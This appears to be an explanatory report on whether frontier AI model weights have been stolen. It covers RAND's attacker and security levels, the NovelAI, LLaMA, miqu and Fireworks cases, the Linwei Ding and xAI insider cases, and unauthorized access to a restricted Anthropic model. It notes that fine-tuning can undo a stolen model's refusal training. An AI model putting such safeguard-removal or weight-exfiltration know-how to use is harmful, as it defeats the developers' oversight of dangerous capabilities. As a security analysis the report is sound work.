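# Has a frontier AI model ever been stolen, and does the case for securing such models depend on it?

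## What does it mean to steal a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and sell access to them over the internet, but keep the models on servers they control. The companies guard each model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable computers can run the model without the company's consent. Security researchers and some of the companies therefore urge heavy spending to protect weights from thieves, above all foreign intelligence services. Yet nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer that does not let outsiders download its models.

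Anthropic delayed a new frontier model's pre-training (the long first stage of training) by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), citing the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is acute for weight theft, because the event that would settle the argument over safeguards is the theft they are meant to prevent.

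### Weights, and what a holder needs to run them

A language model is a long series of calculations that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the predictions. The model's abilities emerge in the weights through this process rather than being written by hand. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

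That makes one file the product of nearly everything a developer has paid for. The American research organization RAND, whose 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* shaped the debate, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive single training run on record grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

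The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that it never released. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent of this kind of spending. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, also cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Salaries are an additional expense, and an older Epoch AI study estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs. The OpenAI and Anthropic totals each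 cover several models, so neither is the cost of a single model. But someone who steals a model's file avoids paying for the failed experiments as well as the successful run.

Running the model takes much less than producing its weights. The holder needs computers, some engineering skill and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that use the weights. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a thief can't always infer it fully, but that all these needs are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that rate, a 200,000-word novel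 would cost less than $1.50.

Although running a model costs little per page, running it at scale is expensive. Press figures relayed by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing to serve its customers. Its total bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Costs on this scale matter to a government that wants to use a stolen model across its economy, but not to a thief who wants help with one attack.

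The developer's safeguards mostly stop working once a copy of the model leaves the company. A company can monitor the requests that reach its own servers and cut off a user who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't monitor a copy on somebody else's machines. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can undo that with fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

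Stolen weights become outdated as better models arrive within months. Nevo argues that how much this matters depends on the thief's purpose. For a country competing to have the best models, the weights do lose value, although stealing them might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do serious harm, the developer's newer models hardly matter, because a stolen model that was good enough for that purpose on the day of the theft is still good enough.

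### Five events that pass for model theft

News reports use "model theft" for events that leave the taker with very different things. One question is enough to identify each.

| Event | Test | What the taker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Did an intruder or insider copy a closed model's weights out of the developer's control? | The complete model, for good |
| Leak | Did someone to whom the developer had given the weights pass them on? | The complete model, for good |
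| Unauthorized access | Did someone use the model without permission while the weights stayed where they were? | The model's answers, until the developer ends the access |
| Distillation | Did someone train a new model on this model's answers? | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Theft of code or algorithmic insights | Did someone take the knowledge of how to build models, without the finished weights? | Help in building models, for those with the means to build |

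Weight theft and leaks have the same result but test different defenses. A leak happens after the developer has chosen to share the weights and trusts the recipients not to pass them on, as Meta did when it gave researchers its LLaMA model in 2023. Weight theft happens when the developer meant to keep the weights to itself. An employee who smuggles the file out commits weight theft, because the company let that person work with the weights on its own systems and never released a copy. The table excludes open-weight models because anyone may download their weights, which leaves nothing to steal.

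People differ most over whether to call distillation theft. RAND's 2024 study lists it among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, because the study's scope includes imitating a model as well as copying it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, an episode that Denain and Wu mention. Even if the accusation is correct in every detail, MiniMax did not copy Claude's weights. People who count distillation as model theft will conclude that frontier models are stolen all the time, while others may conclude that none has ever been stolen.

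*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways to train a model, improve it after the main training and run it more efficiently. Insights are valuable because they substitute for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. Insights are also hard to contain. A model's weights sit in a file so large that a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out, whereas an insight may be spread over code, documents and people's memories, and some of the most important are short enough to slip out in a conversation at a party.

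Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights provide a capability that works at once, while stolen insights provide the ability to build models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival who had learned the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on, provided it already had the chips, data and engineers. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 also suggest the value of insights. If nine-tenths of the research computing went on something other than final training runs, and much of that on finding out what works, a well-equipped rival might gain more from the findings than from the weights, though a small criminal group would gain more from the weights.

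### Grades of attacker and grades of defense

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the OC grades unchanged in 2026.

| Attacker grade | Rough size of the operation | Matching defense |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
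| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
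| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND grades operations, not countries. Under its definitions, each top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The same government may therefore spend $10 million or $1 billion on an operation, depending on how much it wants the model.

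Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds stricter ones. At SL2, a company follows good industry practice throughout and keeps weights only on servers. SL3 reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 disconnects the stored weights from outside networks, except where the model is in use. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

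These levels rest on the judgment of about 30 experts whom the RAND team interviewed, and nobody has measured how often each level holds against attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Two arguments about the threat

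People who doubt the danger and people who think theft is inevitable tend to talk past each other, because the doubters start from the record of AI companies and the others start from the record of everyone else. The doubters' case, called the *no-precedent argument* here, has the following steps.

1. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading closed developer.
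2. If such a theft had happened, the public would very probably know by now.
3. So, very probably, none has happened, although the weights have been worth stealing for years.
4. What nobody has managed or bothered to do in those years is unlikely to happen in the next few.
5. So the threat is overstated, and so is the need for costly defenses.

The attitude behind it is older than frontier AI. In RAND's *The Digital Underworld* (2016), the management scientist Martin Libicki attributed much spending on cybersecurity to fear. He said that "in practice, very little happens" because very few of the attackers who can bring down a network want to. Libicki was speaking of disruption in general, and people with no interest in bringing down a network may still want to steal a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

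Premise 2, which concerns the chance that a theft would have become public by now, is the one to test against the evidence. If that chance is low, the clean record in premise 1 is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but the experts were in a position to know.

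The opposing case can be called the *matter-of-time argument*.

1. A frontier model's weights are worth as much to states and criminals as the most prized secrets of other industries and of governments.
2. Sooner or later, thieves have taken practically everything of comparable value, even from organizations that invested heavily in security.
3. AI companies do not protect weights better than those organizations protected their secrets.
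4. So somebody will steal a frontier model's weights, and only the date is uncertain.

Its supporters cite many examples. RAND lists organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft. Nevo adds the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and has been attributed by investigators to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers planted backdoors in 18,000 organizations through a software supplier's updates, then focused on more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and the US Treasury.

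Nevo also calculates the risk from insiders at a hypothetical company where 50 employees can read the weights and the head of the company is 98 percent sure that each one is honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a theft. The result depends heavily on the 98 percent figure, which is assumed rather than observed. With 99.9 percent confidence in each employee, the chance that all stay honest rises to about 95 percent.

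Here too, the evidence must test premise 2, which is a claim about a rate. A list of famous breaches cannot establish a rate because it leaves out the secrets that nobody managed to steal. A break-in at an organization also does not mean that the intruders took its most valuable possession. The test requires a reference class of past cases similar enough to frontier weights, and a count of what thieves took and failed to take in those cases.

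## Has a frontier model ever been stolen?

As of December 5, 2026, no developer or official body has publicly confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights from a leading closed developer. The first premise of the no-precedent argument therefore stands, but people often mistake this narrow claim for the broader one that weights never get out. They have got out at least three times: from the image service NovelAI in 2022, from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Of these cases, only NovelAI's meets the test for weight theft, and its model was far from the frontier. In October 2026, intruders also reached unfinished models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses.

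### NovelAI, October 2022

Anlatan owns NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted storytelling. The service launched an image generator on October 3, 2022. Three days later, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, the online storage where programmers keep their work. The files soon spread as a torrent, a kind of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

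Nobody outside Anlatan had permission to hold the weights. Customers typed a description and got a picture back. Anlatan announced the breach, and in a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub it complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. This is the public case that best fits the definition of weight theft, because an outsider took a closed model's weights and the owner confirmed it.

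The NovelAI theft is less informative about frontier models. NovelAI had built its generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had released for anyone to download about six weeks earlier. The thief gained only NovelAI's improvements to a free model, mainly better pictures in the style of Japanese animation. NovelAI was also a small, young company, so its defenses are a poor guide to those of a developer that spends billions of dollars a year.

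Hobbyists afterward blended NovelAI's weights into models of their own by averaging the numbers in two files, and then blended the results again. Many of the anime-style image models that people shared in the following years descended from NovelAI's. Takedown notices, which can remove a particular file from a particular site, do little against descendants with new names and slightly different numbers.

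### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in several sizes. It offered the weights case by case, under a noncommercial license, to academic researchers and to people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), someone posted a torrent of the model a week later, on March 3, on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread from there. CyberScoop reported that someone also filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

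Who posted it remains unclear. Meta did not deny the leak, and Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process." The poster may have been an approved researcher, someone who got approval under false pretenses, or a friend of either. In each case it was a leak, because Meta had chosen to send out the weights and nobody had to break into anything.

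Of the three models, LLaMA came closest to the frontier. In Meta's own tests, the largest version, with 65 billion weights, matched the best language models that Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind had described, which placed it among the best models known to outsiders. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, the previous August, and released it eleven days after the leak. LLaMA was also awkward to use, because Meta had trained it only to continue a text, not to follow instructions.

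Meta tried to contain the spread by sending takedown requests, and GitHub passed one on to a user whose page hosted the model. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. Meta still defended the policy that had allowed the spread, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices. In July 2023, Meta went further and released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

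Predictions about the consequences differed. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* argued that wide access would do more good than harm, though it noted that Meta's copyright would deter conscientious researchers, but not criminals, from using the leaked copy. Stanford researchers had already fine-tuned a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, and were holding back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Four months after the leak, Llama 2 gave everyone a better model legally, so it is hard to say how much harm or good the leak itself caused.

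### The Mistral model posted as "miqu," January 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The user did not name a developer in the post, but the model used the same prompt format as those of Mistral, a Paris company that gave away the weights of some models and sold access to others. A machine learning scientist at JP Morgan wondered whether the name was short for "Mistral quantized." Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely, which lets it run on cheaper computers but somewhat reduces its quality.

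The guess was good. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the file, as VentureBeat reported. The file was a quantized copy of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognize its own work. Mistral had made the model in a hurry to start working with a few selected customers.

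By the test in the previous section, the Mistral incident was a leak, because Mistral had already given the weights to the customer and the employee who posted them did not have to get past any of Mistral's own defenses. In the discussion under the leaked files, *Might consider attribution*, an angry user insisted that this was "a STOLEN model," which is fair in ordinary speech, since Mistral never agreed to publication.

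In most of the first tests by enthusiasts, which The Decoder summarized, miqu equaled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had released. In some it beat Mistral Medium, the company's best paid model, and on one test only GPT-4 did better. These quick trials, run within days of the leak, were too rough to show small differences, but they indicate that miqu was a strong model and that GPT-4, by then ten months old, was still ahead. Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, a small model, in September 2023. Like NovelAI's generator, then, miqu was an improvement on a model that anyone could download, although a much larger one.

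Mensch left a comment that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. The leaked copy was slightly degraded, and Mistral never released the original. Users converted the weights back to the usual format so that they could train them further, but this did not restore the lost precision. The leak did no obvious damage to Mistral's business. About a month later, the company launched Mistral Large, a stronger model, and sold access to it through its own servers and Microsoft's.

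### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. A second intrusion began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks's development machines. The next day, the attackers reached those machines and ran their own program on them, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

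In its first bulletin, on October 9, the company reported no sign that the intruders had reached any customer's model. On November 9, it reported that they had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are the keys and passwords that programs use to log in. A Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights and adds that the investigation was continuing and might find more.

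If the intruders copied those files, they stole model weights, though unfinished ones. Fireworks has confirmed that the intruders had access, but not that they copied the files. Neither Greig nor Claims Journal identifies the models or their owners.

The Fireworks models were probably a long way from the frontier. According to an announcement from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company, 95 percent of Fireworks' output comes from specialized models, which are typically open models that a business has adapted with its own data. The productivity software company Notion, for example, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) lists the losses that three customers have described, none of which was a model: driver's license data at Uber, records of coding agents' work at the software company Cursor, and chat transcripts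 at Notion.

The attackers may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated criminal group and connected the breaches to "LLMjacking," in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models, resell it and leave the victim with the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Such a group could make money from a working key immediately, whereas half-trained weights would need much more work. Still, the case shows that a model's weights can be exposed through a supplier's supplier, so developers that let other companies host their models depend on security they don't control.

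### The four cases compared

| Case | Who had permission to hold the weights | How they got out | How near the frontier | How the company responded | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Only the developer | An intruder broke into its code repositories | Far: an adapted version of a free image model | Announced the breach and sent takedown notices | Weight theft |
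| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta and the researchers it approved | Someone posted them on a message board | Near the best published models, behind the unreleased GPT-4 | Sent takedown requests but kept sharing models | Leak |
| Mistral's "miqu," January 2024 | Mistral and a few early customers | A customer's employee posted them | Fairly near, but behind GPT-4 | Asked for credit and left the files up | Leak |
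| Customers' unfinished models at Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Fireworks and the customers concerned | Intruders reached them during two break-ins | Unknown, probably far | Notified customers and the police and hired investigators | Weight theft if the intruders made copies |

No row in the table records the theft of a frontier model. The two models that came near the frontier, LLaMA and miqu, got out because their developers had shared them, so stronger defenses around the developers' own servers would not have stopped either leak. Giving copies to fewer people, or letting customers use the model without holding the file, might have helped. The two leaks are therefore weak evidence for the matter-of-time argument, which is about thieves who defeat a defense. They are better evidence about what happens after a leak, since neither developer got the weights back. Meta tried to stop the spread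 and failed, and Mistral did not try.

### Why RAND counts one or two cases and the Safety Report counts none

Two of the most widely cited documents on the subject seem to contradict each other. In 2024, RAND wrote that at least one leading model, "and arguably two," had leaked irretrievably. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, reported "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025.

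RAND's one or two cases are leaks. The footnote to its sentence cites two news articles, The Verge's on LLaMA and VentureBeat's on miqu. Bengio and colleagues name both theft and leakage as ways outsiders might get hold of a closed model, but their negative statement covers only theft. Both statements can therefore be true, and RAND's cases are not proof that thieves have already taken a frontier model.

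RAND does not explain the word "arguably," but the likeliest reason for it is that miqu was the doubtful case, since it was an old model by Mistral's own account and weaker than GPT-4. One could raise a similar doubt about LLaMA, given what OpenAI had in private by March 2023. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on whether it is compared with publicly known models or with all existing ones. Outsiders can only make the first comparison, so their counts of stolen frontier models will tend to include some that were behind unreleased models.

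Neither RAND nor the Safety Report counts the theft from NovelAI, which said that an intruder took its closed model's weights in 2022. RAND had a good reason to leave it out, because its sentence concerns only the most capable models. The sentence in the Safety Report has no such limit, so taken literally it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues presumably had larger models in mind, since the same passage describes closed models as costing hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Their claim would be safe if it were limited to frontier models and leading closed developers.

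### How firm the finding is for 2026

The Safety Report, written by more than 30 people with guidance from over 100 experts, supports the negative finding up to December 2025. For the eleven months since, the finding rests on news coverage, which is weaker evidence. Fireworks is the closest thing to a counterexample in that coverage. Two other stories from 2026 sounded like thefts of a frontier model but were not.

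The first concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had limited it to a group of 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defenses before a wider release. In April people outside the group gained access, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the model had "leaked." They were able to use the model but did not get its weights, so this was unauthorized access rather than theft of the model. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told the magazine that "it was bound to happen," because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His argument is sensible for logins but does not apply to the weights, because the partner companies did not need to hold them to use the model.

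In September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. They said the companies used distillation (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026), which does not require a copy of the weights.

Criminals' own claims need a different kind of caution. A hacker using the name "emirking" once offered 20 million OpenAI account credentials for sale on a criminal forum. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach* explains that OpenAI found no evidence of a breach and that the data had probably come from malware on users' own computers. An offer of stolen frontier weights would raise the same problem, because the seller would profit from exaggeration and outsiders could not check the claim. LLaMA and miqu were different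 because anyone could download and run the files, and miqu's developer confirmed the origin within days. A private offer to sell frontier weights should count as unproven until the developer or an official body confirms it.

An unproven theft may still have happened, however, and a company's first denial does not settle the matter. Fireworks found no sign on October 9 that anyone had reached its customers' models, but a month later it reported that intruders had reached them. News accounts differ on which of the two break-ins exposed the models. If it was the first, as Claims Journal's account implies, the company's initial check missed the exposure.

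## What else has been taken from AI companies?

Nobody has confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but insiders and intruders have taken other valuable things from leading AI companies. These cases matter to both arguments about the threat. If thieves keep getting close to the weights, luck may explain the lack of a confirmed theft, but if they only ever reach ordinary documents, companies may be guarding the weights better than everything else. One of the cases ended in a criminal conviction, and most of the others rest on one side's account.

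### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired the engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files from the company's network to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors initially put the number at more than 500.

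The files described how Google builds the supercomputers it uses to train and run models such as Gemini. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines it assembles around graphics chips bought from another company, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one task.

Meanwhile, Ding was preparing for a career in China. In June 2022, less than a month after he began copying, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that cited experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." He didn't tell Google about either company.

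To guard against this kind of theft, Google logged file transfers, monitored some of the data leaving its network and restricted the documents to employees who needed them for their work, but Ding was one of those employees. The company first caught him in December 2023, when he copied more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the earlier copying, which had begun 19 months before.

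The evidence had been in Google's records for most of that time, but the company looked for it only after Ding had promoted his business to investors. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing. The case became public in March, when a grand jury indicted him.

In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of stolen documents. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

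In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven theft convictions, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

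*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so the sanctions don't supply the evidence of state involvement that Chhabria found missing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

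It is also unclear whether anyone in China ever received the documents. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The theft convictions don't settle this, because a person can commit trade secret theft without using what he took.

Even with every file, Zhisuan could not have run Gemini. The documents would have helped a company with money, engineers and a chip manufacturer build computers like Google's, but it would still have had to train its own model. Ding's job authorized him to see confidential information about the AI models that the data centers supported, but prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking weights or say whether he could have reached them.

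### Xuechen Li and xAI

The accusations against Xuechen Li are much less settled. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he copied trade secrets to his own devices on July 25, 2025, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

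xAI said it discovered the copying on August 11 during a routine review of its security logs. It alleged that Li then confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note, but also changed the password to an account holding some of the files. The company sued him on August 28, so the public heard about the case within five weeks of the alleged copying. xAI claimed that the information could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research, though as the plaintiff it had good reason to give a high estimate.

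Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California acted on some of these claims on September 2, 2025, when she signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). She found xAI's evidence sufficient for a temporary order and told Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. She also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded that some kind of order would follow, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. A temporary order preserves the situation while a case goes on and does not decide whether Li stole anything.

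xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of using new hires to obtain xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. In her February ruling, quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." She thought that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees, but they were not the defendants.

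xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed that too on June 15, this time for good. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had objected to questions about Li's past projects during hiring. Lin considered these routine and wrote that the opposite ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

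These rulings clear OpenAI of the claims in the suit but don't settle what Li did. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this early stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support the claims. Lin's remark that Li and a colleague "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices," quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, should therefore be read as restating an allegation, not as a finding of fact. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, who never worked there. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out in their *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that Li transferred the code to OpenAI.

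If xAI's account is right, Li left with the company's entire source code, which would help a rival see how xAI builds and trains its models. Source code is closer to a finished model than Google's chip designs are, but a rival still couldn't run Grok without the weights.

xAI says that it needed 17 days to notice the copying, against 19 months at Google. Yet Li had already resigned by then. For code, a late discovery can still limit the damage, because a court can keep an engineer out of a rival's laboratory before he puts the knowledge to use. A thief with a complete set of weights could run the model at once and could make more copies, so a log review two weeks later might do little good.

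### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In fall 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports the arrest. A court ordered the engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors argued for detention by citing "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia," according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Those ties alone do not show that the engineer worked for the Saudi government.

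These charges are unproven. If they are correct, the engineer wanted the kind of algorithmic insight that people can share in conversation. Nobody could obtain a model's weights by recording conversations, though executives might discuss where the company keeps them or who can access them.

### Outsiders at OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. According to Metz's sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

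OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, which outsiders can't check. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

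The Mistral incident of May 2026 became public much faster, but the two sides describe different losses. It began with an attack on TanStack, a third-party software package that many programmers use in their own software. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, led to the publication of altered versions of the software kit that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. One version collected passwords and keys from the computers of customers who installed it, while others did not work. Each was available for about three hours.

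Mistral (2026) reported in its security advisory that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's infrastructure. It published the first version of the advisory on May 12, the day after the first altered packages appeared, and closed the investigation on May 14. But hackers claimed to have taken about 450 of Mistral's code repositories and offered them for sale at $25,000.

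In its advisory, Mistral discussed the altered packages but did not mention stolen repositories or weights, so it neither confirmed nor denied the hackers' claim. Mistral's account and the hackers' could both be true, because developers often keep code on their own computers, along with keys to services that store more of it. An intruder could copy that code and use those keys without touching the company's main servers. But the hackers were trying to make a sale, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The number of repositories is also a poor guide to their value, since a repository may contain an important training program or a few abandoned scripts.

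The offer gives little reason to think that the hackers had the weights of Mistral's best closed models, although it doesn't rule that out. The asking price, which is only weak evidence, would be strangely low for a valuable closed model that had cost millions of dollars to train. Someone selling stolen material would also want to advertise the most valuable part of it.

In April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a contractor. Unlike in the earlier cases, they were able to use the model itself, though they did not get its weights. This was a serious failure because the model's danger lay in what it could do for its users. For an outsider who wanted help with one cyberattack, a few days of access might have been nearly as useful as the weights.

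### OpenAI's agents

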